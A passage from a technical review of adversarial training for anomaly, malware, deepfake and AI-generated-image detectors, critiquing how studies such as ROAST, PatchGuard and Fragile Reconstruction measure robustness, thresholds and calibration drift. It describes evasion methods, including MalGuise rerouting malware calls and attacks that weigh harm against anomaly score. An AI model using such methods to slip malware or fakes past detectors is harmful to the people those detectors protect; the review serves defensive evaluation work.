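| With a U-Net instead of the transformer | 0.847 | 0.151 |

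The ResNet-50 and U-Net are both convolutional networks. The same pseudo-anomalies and the same kind of training gave them little protection.

It is also unclear which attack produced the published figures. Nafez and colleagues define the attack as lowering the score of an anomalous image, but an appendix describes one that makes defective patches look normal and normal patches look defective, which can raise the image's score. For example, if one patch scores 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the image scores 0.26. Lowering the defective patch to 0.3 but raising the others to 0.4 increases the image's score to 0.40, whereas leaving the normal patches alone would have reduced it to 0.14. If the published figures come from the appendix's attack on patches, they overstate PatchGuard's resistance to evasion, and this might explain why AUROC on capsules rises from 0.718 to 0.796 under attack. Nafez and colleagues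 say in the appendix that PatchGuard also resists the more direct attack on the image's score, but they give no figures for it.

### From these detectors to an autoencoder

COBRA measures similarity to stored normal images, and PatchGuard classifies patches. Neither scores inputs by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so we can't infer from their AUROCs how well an autoencoder would do with the margin loss.

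The training procedure carries over. A developer can distort normal sensor readings, discard the results that still look normal, attack the rest by targeting the detector's own score, and train on both groups. COBRA's ablation is good evidence that both the attacks and the artificial anomalies matter. Knowing which features the distortion changed could also help, since an autoencoder produces a separate error for each feature.

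The closest evidence on reconstruction comes from DRAEM, a detector that reconstructs each image, uses a second network to detect defects, and trains on pseudo-anomalies. Nafez and colleagues trained both networks adversarially. On MVTec-AD, DRAEM's AUROC under attack rose from 0.051 to 0.192, while its clean AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.830. DRAEM's score comes from the second network, so this experiment doesn't test reconstruction error. But it does show that a detector can combine reconstruction, pseudo-anomalies and adversarial training and still be easy to fool.

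### ROAST and medical sensors

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which a neural network predicts a patient's future glucose level, risk of death or risk of sepsis from sensor readings. An attacker alters the readings to make the prediction wrong, which might lead to an unnecessary dose of insulin. An anomaly detector checks the readings before the network uses them and is meant to block the altered ones.

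ROAST changes which data the detector trains on. People's readings vary a lot, and Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a detector trained on everyone learns too broad an idea of normal. They proceed as follows:

1. Attack the prediction network using each patient's readings.
2. Score the impact at each moment as a weight times the squared change in the reading. Raising glucose from 110 to 190 mg/dL, for example, gives the weight times 6,400.
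3. Group the patients into two clusters according to how this score varies over time.
4. Keep the cluster with the lower median impact, which they call less vulnerable.
5. Train the detector on those patients' normal readings and on altered readings made from them.

The weight reflects how strongly the reading is associated with the predicted outcome. The experiments alter only one kind of reading per dataset, so the weight is the same for every patient and doesn't affect their ranking. The "less vulnerable" patients are therefore those whose readings the attack changed less. They make up 3 of the 12 patients in the diabetes dataset OhioT1DM, 889 of 13,000 in the hospital dataset MIMIC, and 11,299 of 40,336 in the sepsis dataset PhysioNet CinC.

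The last step differs from the outlier exposure of Hendrycks and colleagues, although Elnawawy and colleagues give it the same name. They describe the training as unsupervised and give no separate loss for the altered readings. They say these readings widen the region the detector accepts, which reduces false alarms after training on so few patients. For an autoencoder, this means learning to reconstruct altered readings, the opposite of what the margin loss trains it to do.

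They tested five detectors:

- k-nearest neighbours (kNN) compares a reading with the most similar training examples.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data.
- MAD-GAN uses generative networks to model how several signals vary together over time.
- Deep SVDD maps the training data into a small sphere and measures how far new data fall from its centre.
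- An LSTM autoencoder scores ten consecutive readings by their mean reconstruction error.

Of the detectors tested, only the LSTM autoencoder relies on reconstruction error alone, but the main results cover only the other three: kNN, the SVM and MAD-GAN. ROAST increased the recall of these three by an average of 16.2% under a black-box attack and 3.93% under FGSM, a white-box attack, compared with training on normal data from all patients.

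These are relative gains, not percentage points, so a gain of 16.2% would raise a recall of 0.60 to about 0.70. The gains also varied widely. The black-box figure is an average over nine combinations of dataset and detector. The SVM on MIMIC gained 89.8%, while the other eight gained about 7% on average. Under FGSM, kNN gained 9.90%, the SVM gained 1.88%, and MAD-GAN did not gain at all.

For kNN, the higher recall under FGSM came with many more false alarms. Its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, which means that false alarms rose from about 0.7 to 1.5 for each correct alarm. The other two detectors kept their precision.

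Results that include the LSTM autoencoder are available only as averages over all five detectors and all three datasets. For the patients ROAST left out of training, recall averaged over the detectors, datasets and four attacks rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so excluding these patients didn't leave them less protected. But these comparisons do not hold the FPR fixed. The LSTM autoencoder's threshold is the median error on its training data. The baseline trains only on normal readings, so about half of normal readings should set off the alarm. Half of ROAST's training data is altered readings, so the same rule can give a very different FPR.

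The main limit of the study is that no attack targeted the detector's own score. The attackers wanted to mislead the prediction network and didn't know that a detector existed. They kept their readings within plausible ranges, but made no attempt to lower the reconstruction error or any other anomaly score. An attacker who knew about the detector could instead look for a reading x′ that maximises

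harm to the prediction − c × anomaly score of x′

where c sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Gradients are available for both parts if the detector is an LSTM autoencoder. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack could reduce recall and leave it to future work. Their results therefore concern altered readings that nobody has tried to hide from the detector.

### Anomalies unlike those in training

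A detector trained on chosen anomalies may learn to catch only similar ones. Suppose the tank's developer makes pseudo-anomalies by pushing the two gauge readings apart. The detector may become very good at catching readings that disagree and still accept (0.99, 0.99), because no training example had both gauges at the same dangerous level.

Researchers who use artificial anomalies worry that a detector may learn to recognise only the anomalies it was trained on. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Astrid and colleagues see the same problem in training on real anomalies, which are usually too few and too alike. Mirzaei and colleagues warn that borrowed anomaly datasets can bias a detector towards the anomalies they contain.

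Their answers differ. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend variety, and report that a detector trained on house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, could also detect emojis. Astrid and colleagues let the second network find the distortions, so nobody has to guess what anomalies look like. Mirzaei and colleagues prefer pseudo-anomalies that stay close to normal data, which should give the detector a tight boundary around that data. *TPA-AD* (2026) argues similarly that, for vibration data from machine bearings, pseudo-anomalies need not copy the shape of real faults if they lie just outside the normal region. The tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, by Astrid and colleagues, and in *TPA-AD* did not involve evasion attacks.

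COBRA's results are better evidence, because the defects in MVTec-AD are real and the network had trained only on artificial ones. PatchGuard's medical results are similar. It never trained on a tumour, but its AUROC for brain tumours was 0.943 on clean scans and 0.810 under attack.

The choice of artificial anomalies makes a large difference. Mirzaei and colleagues kept the rest of COBRA fixed and replaced its pseudo-anomalies with those of other methods. In the ImageNet test, one kind of object is normal and other kinds are anomalies.

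| Artificial anomalies | MVTec-AD, clean / attacked | ImageNet, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 / 0.108 | 0.728 / 0.325 |
| Rotated images | 0.614 / 0.129 | 0.827 / 0.582 |
| Pieces cut and pasted within an image | 0.862 / 0.708 | 0.675 / 0.434 |
| Images from a large generative model | 0.686 / 0.364 | 0.873 / 0.641 |
| COBRA's mixture | 0.891 / 0.751 | 0.852 / 0.570 |

Cutting and pasting produces small local faults, much like industrial defects, and works well on MVTec-AD. Rotation hardly helps there but works well on ImageNet. This roughly fits the objection that protection depends on how closely the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones. COBRA's mixture does reasonably well on both datasets, so variety helps, but Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that their method is stronger on defects in texture than on unfamiliar objects. PatchGuard was less sensitive to the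 choice of generator. Four other generators gave it AUROCs between 0.603 and 0.665 under attack on MVTec-AD, compared with 0.711 for its own, but all of them are similar in that they alter part of an image.

Unfamiliar attacks caused fewer problems than unfamiliar anomalies. PatchGuard was trained only against ten-step PGD, and its AUROC on MVTec-AD stayed between 0.692 and 0.748 under five other attacks, including AutoAttack and two designed for networks that label regions of an image. These attacks find perturbations in different ways, but all of them target the same scores. Nafez and colleagues also tested budgets measured in Euclidean length, and the largest lowered AUROC only to 0.772. This was a much milder test, because that budget allows a change of length about 0.5, whereas changing every value by the training budget of 8/255 would give a length of about 12.

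ROAST uses an attack to choose patients. Elnawawy and colleagues chose them with one attack and tested with another, for every pair of four attacks. Average recall was 0.71, close to the 0.73 when the two attacks matched. PGD was the exception, with an average recall of 0.62, below the 0.65 for detectors trained on normal and altered readings from all patients.

Where real anomalies are available, they can supplement artificial ones. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) uses surveillance videos labeled only by whether they contain an abnormal event. A first model predicts which segments are abnormal, but its errors make those predictions a poor basis for adversarial training. FrameShield therefore also trains on normal videos with an added distorted region that moves from frame to frame, so the abnormal frames are known exactly. It keeps the real events in training because they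 add variety.

An intruder poses a harder problem than any of these test sets, because the intruder can choose an anomaly after learning what the detector was trained on. The search that Bouman and Heskes recommend could help, since a developer could add the strange outputs it finds, such as (0.99, 0.99) in the tank, to the anomalies in the margin loss. The developer would still have to decide which of those outputs are abnormal, since the operator wants a low error on unfamiliar but harmless readings.

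## Malware and deepfake detectors: thresholds and transfer after adversarial training

Studies of autoencoder detectors rarely report the TPR at a fixed FPR after adversarial training, and few test the trained detector against attacks built on several other models. Elnawawy and colleagues, for example, report recall and precision for ROAST, but both metrics depend on the threshold. A recent malware study fixes the FPR, and a recent deepfake study tests transfer at length. Both use classifiers trained on labelled examples of both classes, so their figures don't apply directly to an autoencoder, but any detector that compares a score with a threshold can have the same problems.

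The nearest result for an autoencoder is in *ARAE*, where Salehi and colleagues fixed the TPR instead, at 99.5%, and compared FPRs on digits. ARAE had the same AUROCs as LSA, an earlier autoencoder that also learns how likely each code is, but its FPR was lower, in some cases by more than half. But the two networks differ in more than their training, and fixing the TPR requires labelled anomalies. Salehi and colleagues report only AUROC for performance under attack. When they altered normal images of the digit 8 by up to 0.05 per pixel, the AUROC was 0.86 for ARAE and 0.56 for LSA.

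### Calibration drift

Adversarial training changes the scores of both normal data and anomalies, so a threshold chosen before training may give a different false positive rate afterwards. This calibration drift can make an ineffective defence appear to work.

Suppose the errors follow bell curves with means of 0.30 for normal inputs and 0.50 for anomalies, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for normal inputs, at 0.416. The developer then retrains the network, and every error rises by 0.05.

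| | Threshold | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.416 | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 |
| After retraining, old threshold | 0.416 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| After retraining, new threshold | 0.466 | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 |

At the old threshold, the detector seems to miss far fewer anomalies, but a plant monitor that makes 2,880 decisions a day would now raise about 266 false alarms instead of 29. Recalibration, which means choosing a new threshold from the new scores of clean data, removes both the extra false alarms and the apparent gain in detection. AUROC does not change, because retraining shifted the scores of clean and anomalous data by the same amount.

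Downward drift in reconstruction error makes a harmless change look bad. If retraining had lowered every error by 0.05, the TPR at the old threshold would have dropped to 75%, with almost no false alarms.

Lo and colleagues observed such a shift with a real defence, PrincipaLS, which raises the errors of both normal images and anomalies but keeps a gap between them. An operator who installed PrincipaLS and kept the old threshold could get more false alarms, even if the detector separated the two groups better.

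### How much clean data a threshold needs

Even a freshly calibrated threshold is an estimate. If a detector's true FPR is 1% and its developer tests it on 1,000 clean inputs, the expected number of false alarms is 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The measured FPR could easily fall between 0.4% and 1.6%.

A threshold chosen from 1,000 clean inputs is about equally imprecise, and its true FPR is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. In the example above, those rates correspond to TPRs of 92% and 97%. A five-point difference between two detectors could therefore come entirely from error in setting their thresholds. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as much clean data.

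Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a rule that at least gets the average right. To get an FPR of α from n clean scores, sort the scores in increasing order and raise an alarm only above score number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.01, k is 991. A new clean score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places among the old ones, and only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001. With only 50 clean scores, k would be 51. No such score exists, so the rule sets an infinite threshold and the detector never raises an alarm.

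The proof requires that the developer finish training before scoring the calibration data and that the new clean data come from the same source as the old. Its guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do worse.

Yun and colleagues tested the rule on a detector of attacks on an image classifier. The detector resembles an autoencoder because part of its score comes from small networks that reconstruct the classifier's intermediate features from its final ones. It is trained only on clean images. With a target FPR of 5% and 5,000 calibration images, the FPR on 5,000 other images was 5.58%. With calibration samples of 100 images, the FPR averaged 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.25 points with samples of 2,500, but this is too low because the samples came from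 the same pool of 5,000 images and overlapped heavily. For independent samples of 2,500, it would be about 0.44 points.

### When normal data changes

No amount of old data helps if the new clean data is different. Yun and colleagues kept the 5% threshold and altered the clean images in ways that had nothing to do with an attack:

| Change to clean images | FPR at old threshold | FPR after recalibration |
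|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Low FPRs increase the most in relative terms. In a separate test, random noise of up to 32/255 raised a 5% FPR to 17.5% and a 1% FPR to 12.4%.

Recalibration brought the FPR back to about 5% in every case, but Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector still caught at the new thresholds. Another of their experiments suggests that recalibration can substantially reduce detection. They used a related score, which compares each altered image with its original, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of dataset and network. With a threshold set only on cropped clean images, the detector caught 96.1% of attacks, but its FPR was 26.6% on flipped images and 22.3% on noisy ones. With a threshold set on a mixture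 of all three kinds, the FPR was between 4.3% and 5.6% on each, but the detection rate fell by 7.7 points to 88.4%.

One threshold may also suit some kinds of normal data much better than others. Bunzel and Siwakoti's additional detector, RLD, uses a threshold of 0.160 for all traffic. Its score averages about 0.037 on unaltered camera traffic and 0.12 on unaltered ARP spoofing. A rise of 0.05 in every score would leave the average camera sequence well below the threshold but put the average ARP sequence over it.

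Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, measured this kind of change in a working system. They followed the logs of devices in a Chinese power grid for 18 weeks, using a detector called DeepLog. It learns from normal logs to predict the next entry, and raises an alarm when the actual entry seemed unlikely. These are the false alarms on three devices:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 | Week 18, after a week 9 update |
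|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The researchers knew of no attacks on these devices. On device B, the number of users and the amount of file transfer had changed. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Han and colleagues had no confirmed anomalies in these logs, so they couldn't measure what the update did to the TPR.

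Their method for detecting such changes converts each score into the share of normal data that would set off a false alarm if that score were the threshold, then tests whether the converted scores have the same distribution in old and new data. The test detected the change on devices B and C immediately, but it found no significant change on device A (p = 0.257), even though false alarms there had risen more than fivefold. False alarms come from the extreme end of the distribution, so they can multiply while the distribution as a whole barely changes. An operator who wants a stable FPR should therefore also count false alarms directly.

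The updates retrained the network on logs that an operator had checked, which goes further than moving the threshold and is sometimes necessary. Han and colleagues also tested Kitsune's autoencoders on ten years of traffic recorded at Kyoto University, in which UDP's share rose from about 1% to over 85%. Their reported gains imply that the original network's AUROC was about 0.79 in the first yearly test and 0.53 in the third. Updating the network raised these to 0.88 and 0.75, which recalibrating the threshold alone couldn't have done.

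New attacks can also make a classifier's confidence unreliable. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) examines this in classifiers of network traffic. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. For a classifier built from decision trees, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was close to zero on familiar data, but 0.206 on a test set that included new types of attack. Recalibrating on the old data left the gap at 0.208, while recalibrating on 100 labelled examples of the new data cut it to 0.047.

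Most of the practical benefit came from setting the threshold correctly. Alalawi weighted each missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The original classifier's weighted error was 1.65 per connection at the threshold that would be best if its probabilities were accurate. Tuning the threshold on labelled new data reduced this to 0.13, and recalibrating the probabilities gave the same result. Flagging every connection would have given a weighted error of about 0.43, since 43% of the connections were normal, so using the classifier with the misplaced threshold was much worse than treating everything as an attack.

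Some of the improvement in recall came with more false alarms. For attacks that gain access to a machine from outside, recall rose from 0.08 to 0.55 after recalibration, while the share of normal connections labelled as attacks rose from about 3% to 5%. Recalibration also failed on attacks that looked like normal traffic. When Alalawi left one family of these attacks out of the training data, recall on it was 0.40, and recalibrating lowered it to 0.34.

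An autoencoder's operator needs only clean data to recalibrate, but has to be sure that it is clean. In the example with a normal mean of 0.30, if 20 of the 1,000 inputs used for recalibration are unnoticed anomalies, they have most of the highest errors. A threshold that only 1% of the sample exceeds then falls in the middle of the anomalies' errors, at about 0.50, and the TPR drops from 95% to 50%. A patient intruder could therefore exploit a plant that recalibrates on last month's data without checking it.

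### Malware at three false-positive rates

Developers have to retrain malware detectors regularly because malware changes quickly. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it. Every month, AdvDA trains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 labelled new ones, and learns features that look alike in both. Li and colleagues tested it on the following month's malware, for five months in a row.

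They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD slightly changes every pixel of the program's image, and the result usually doesn't correspond to any working program. MalGuise changes the program itself. It reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code that does nothing, so the malware still works, and it uses the detector's scores to choose which calls to reroute.

For adversarial training, Li and colleagues continued training AdvDA on the altered inputs. They reset the threshold of every version to give FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the same clean programs, so that calibration drift would not favour one version. The results are averages over the three FPRs and five months. Attack success is the share of detected malware that the attack hid.

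| Training attack | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | TPR without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack and did little or nothing against the other. After MalGuise training, PGD's success rate was 100%. PGD training at 8/255 appears to reduce MalGuise's success slightly, from 12.9% to 10.2%, but the rates varied by 7 to 9 points from month to month. At FPRs of 1% and 2%, nearly all the PGD-trained versions did no better than AdvDA or did worse. Li and colleagues explain the poor transfer by noting that PGD spreads small changes over the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger ones in a few places.

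The size of the training perturbations mattered too. Training with perturbations of 2/255 reduced PGD's success rate to 3.2% at that size, but not at 8/255.

Attack success also depended on the FPR. One version of the detector was trained on PGD-altered images of the new malware but unaltered images of the old. PGD at 2/255 hid 40% of the malware this version otherwise detected at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. A lower FPR means a higher threshold, which is easier to get below, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the FPR.

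The lowest attack success doesn't necessarily mean the best protection, because the measure ignores malware that the detector misses anyway. Li and colleagues attacked only programs that all nine versions in the study detected, between 54 and 541 a month depending on the FPR. This makes the comparison fair, but leaves out the malware closest to the threshold. A rough estimate of the share of all malware still caught under attack is

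TPR without attack × (1 − attack success)

For MalGuise, this gives 61% without adversarial training, 66% after training on altered new malware, and 30% after training on altered old and new malware. The last version has the lowest attack success but catches by far the least malware. It also took 18.4 hours to train each month, compared with 0.76 hours for the version that catches the most. All three estimates are probably too high, because the malware that Li and colleagues left out should be easier to hide.

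The thresholds are less certain than the three FPRs make them seem. Li and colleagues appear to have set them on about 2,000 clean programs, so the threshold for a 0.5% FPR depends on about ten files. The clean programs also have no dates, so Li and colleagues assumed that clean software doesn't change over time, which the power-grid logs give reason to doubt.

Li and colleagues suggest running a PGD-trained detector and a MalGuise-trained one together and raising an alarm if either does. They acknowledge that this may affect the FPR. Two detectors with an FPR of 1% each can have a combined FPR of up to 2%. To guarantee 1% overall, the operator would have to set each to 0.5%, where attacks succeed more often.

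### Deepfakes and attacks from other models

Attacks often transfer between undefended detectors. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested whether adversarial training prevents this. They trained five detectors to tell real faces from fake ones, using images from the FaceForensics++ dataset. One of the five, RECCE, also learns to reconstruct faces, but like the others it uses a classifier to decide whether a face is real.

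They attacked each detector with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, an attack designed for fake images that also works on their frequency patterns. No pixel could change by more than 9/255. They computed each attack either on the same kind of detector as the target or on one of the other four. They tested the attacks on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset of faces that none of the detectors had trained on.

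For adversarial training, they replaced 20% of the training images with attacked ones. Some versions trained on attacks computed on one detector and others on attacks from all five. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks:

| Training | Same detector, familiar dataset | Other detector, familiar dataset | Same detector, new dataset | Other detector, new dataset |
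|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On the familiar dataset, every kind of adversarial training helped a lot, and training on attacks from several detectors helped most against attacks from other detectors. On the new dataset, most kinds made the detectors easier to fool. Only FPBA training clearly helped there, and the gain was small.

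AUROC on unattacked images did not reveal this problem. On the new dataset, AUROC was 0.798 without adversarial training and between 0.817 and 0.829 with it.

The good results on the familiar dataset are also weaker than they look. Serrano and colleagues computed all the test attacks on the original detectors, before adversarial training. They label the first column white-box, but for the retrained detectors it reports transfer attacks from an earlier version of the same network. An attacker with access to the retrained detector would compute new perturbations, and nobody knows how often those would succeed, so the 1.1% is not evidence of robustness to white-box attacks.

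The results for individual attacks suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the marks of a particular attack. After PGD training, PGD fooled RECCE on about 0.01% of images, but the weaker FGSM still fooled it on 41.4%. The other four detectors showed the same pattern, with FGSM succeeding on 7% to 43% of images. A network that had become insensitive to small changes should resist the weaker attack too.

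Serrano and colleagues also trained the detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. A comparison with the undefended detectors shows that this training protects poorly against an unfamiliar attack on unfamiliar images. The first figure in each cell is for no adversarial training, and the second is for training on the other two attacks.

| Attack tested | Same detector, familiar dataset | Other detector, familiar dataset | Same detector, new dataset | Other detector, new dataset |
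|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% / 29.7% | 89.8% / 39.5% | 65.1% / 68.1% | 66.7% / 72.9% |
| FGSM | 71.7% / 29.7% | 56.5% / 38.9% | 48.4% / 55.5% | 49.2% / 56.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% / 35.7% | 59.9% / 39.9% | 45.5% / 64.1% | 51.5% / 66.2% |

All six comparisons on the new dataset favour the undefended detectors. The largest difference is for FPBA, whose success rose from 45.5% to 64.1%.

The cause is less clear. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the attacks in their training data, but calibration drift is another possibility. Their measure counts every attacked image that the detector misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without an attack. With an AUROC of about 0.8, there must be many of these. If retraining shifted the scores of new images relative to the threshold, the number of errors could change without any change in how well the detector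 separates real faces from fake ones. Reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR, with and without the attack, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

PGD's success rate against the undefended detectors was also strangely low on the new dataset, at 65.1%. When PGD has full access to a network, it should succeed on almost any image, as it did on 99.6% of the familiar ones with the same network. Serrano and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the attacker's data and the defender's, but both trained on FaceForensics++ and only the test images were new. If the attack wasn't working properly on those images, the results for the new dataset may be little evidence of how the detectors would perform against a competent attacker.

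Their summary measure, the mitigation rate, can also hide the harm. It is the relative fall in attack success, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as 50%. With PGD training, attack success against the same detector on the new dataset rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, yet the reported mitigation rate is still positive (10.3%). Averaging relative changes can produce this mismatch. If one attack's success falls from 20% to 10% and another's rises from 80% to 100%, the average success rises from 50% to 55%, but the average mitigation rate is +12.5%.

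## Detectors of AI-generated images, where the attacker raises the error

Some detectors of AI-generated images also score an input by its reconstruction error, but they flag it when the error is low. They rebuild each image with a generative model, which reproduces generated images better than photographs. An attacker who wants a generated image to pass as a photograph therefore has to raise its error. Two papers from 2026 found that small changes to the image are enough. In one of them, adversarial training gave a detector called DIRE almost no protection. This is weak evidence about adversarially trained autoencoders, because the training attack was much weaker than the test attack and the reconstructing model was never retrained.

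### Why a low error marks a fake

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a short code, which the decoder of an autoencoder turns into a picture. If the encoder recovers roughly the original code from this picture, the decoder returns nearly the same picture. Usually no code exactly reproduces a photograph taken with a camera.

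In the earlier example, the decoder can produce only points on the horizontal axis. A fake at (3, 0) has an error of 0, and a photograph at (3, 1) has an error of 1. A detector that flags any image with an error below 0.5 catches the fake. The attacker can move the fake to (3, 0.6), where its error is 0.6 and the detector no longer flags it.

| | Anomaly detector | Generated-image detector |
|---|---|---|
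| Low error suggests | Normal data | A fake |
| Alarm sounds when the error is | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Evasion attack | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
| False-alarm attack | Raises the error | Lowers the error |

*AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) is a detector based on this idea that needs no training. It measures the error with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by their features in an image classifier. Since the operator doesn't know which generator made an image, AEROBLADE computes the error with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest. On images from seven generators, its TPR was between 96.3% and 99.9% at an FPR of 5%. Three of the seven were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder reconstructed their images well enough to detect them, so Midjourney's autoencoder is probably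 similar to it.

DIRE is older and uses the whole diffusion process. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, run a diffusion model backwards to turn an image x into noise, written I(x), and then forwards to rebuild the image, written R(I(x)). The difference at each pixel is the residual:

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

DIRE classifies an image by passing this residual to a ResNet-50 trained on residuals from photographs and fakes, rather than by comparing the residual's size with a threshold. The diffusion model stays fixed. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.9% across eight generators.

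That figure is probably an artefact. Ricker and colleagues found that in the published data, the residuals of photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail, while the residuals of fakes were lossless PNG files. When they converted the fakes' residuals to JPEG too, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the classifier had learned to recognise the file format.

### Attacks on three detectors

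*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) attacks DIRE, AEROBLADE and LaRE². LaRE² (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to an image's code and measures a diffusion model's error in predicting that noise in a single step. A classifier then takes both the error map and the image as input.

Jiang and colleagues prepared a version of each detector for each of four generators: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM. For each generator they used 80,000 training images and 10,000 test images, half of them photographs from ImageNet. They trained new classifiers instead of using the published ones, but don't say whether they avoided the file-format problem.

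The attack ran 100 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. It followed gradients through the entire reconstruction, recomputing intermediate steps so that they didn't all have to fit in memory. DIRE had been almost perfect on clean images from the generator it was trained on, and the other two had also performed reliably. Under attack, the accuracy of all 12 versions fell to nearly zero. Lowering the pixel limit helped the detectors only a little. At 1/255, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of images correctly, while DIRE failed almost immediately.

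These attacks made fakes look real and photographs look fake. If they had worked only on the fakes, accuracy on the balanced test set would have been about 50%. AEROBLADE only compares the error with a threshold, so an accuracy near zero means that the attack also lowered the errors of nearly all the photographs. An attacker can therefore lower the error here too, at least with full access.

Transfer attacks had a different effect. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator in the training data, average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the detectors giving every image the same label, and compare it with their behavior on pure noise. AEROBLADE labels pure noise as real. If it treats transferred attacks the same way, it missed every fake and raised no false alarms on attacked photographs, which would mean that only the attacks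 that raised the error transferred.

The same 50% could mean the opposite for DIRE, because the version trained on ADM labels pure noise as fake. If a transferred attack has that effect, the detector flags every photograph as well as every fake, and the attack doesn't help someone trying to pass off a fake. Jiang and colleagues describe all these results as successful bypasses, but the share of fakes that evaded each detector would have been a better measure.

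### What happened when the classifiers trained on attacks

AEROBLADE has nothing to train, so Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training on the other two detectors. They trained with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, each with one, two, four and eight PGD steps, and kept the version with the highest accuracy under attack on validation data. They then tested it with the 100-step attack at 8/255.

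| Detector | Generator | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| | FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| | VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% |
| LaRE² | ADM | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| | FLUX | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| | VQDM | 75.5% | 38.5% |

DIRE lost roughly 14 to 36 percentage points of clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. LaRE² did better, especially on FLUX, but its other three results were still below 50%, the score a detector would get under any attack by labeling every image real.

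Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly an attack distorts what the classifier sees. For features φ(x), they measure

ρ(x) = ||φ(attacked x) − φ(x)|| / ||φ(x)||

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the residual by about 90% of its original length. ρ was lower for LaRE², and adversarial training lowered it further. The paper concludes that DIRE's residuals are too faint to withstand an attack, which leaves the classifier nothing reliable to learn from.

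This is plausible, but the two detectors were also trained on very different attacks. Following gradients through the diffusion model for every batch would have taken too much computation, so for DIRE Jiang and colleagues computed the residual of each clean image once and perturbed that residual directly. They converted the pixel budget of 8/255, or 0.031, to a residual budget of 0.0089 without explaining how. Changing a pixel by 0.031 can change its residual by 0.031 even if the reconstruction stays the same, and by more if the reconstruction changes too. If both budgets use the same scale, they trained DIRE on changes less than a third as large as those possible in the test. The training also included none of the patterns that an attack through the diffusion model produces.

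For LaRE², Jiang and colleagues perturbed the image itself and recalculated the error map at each step, although the attack's gradient didn't pass through that calculation. The classifier therefore trained on error maps from real attacked images. It could also learn to rely on the image and ignore the error map. Either could explain why LaRE² did better, so the experiment doesn't show how much working in latent space helped. They also don't say whether the final attack on LaRE² followed gradients through the error map. If it didn't, the 90.3% on FLUX is too high.

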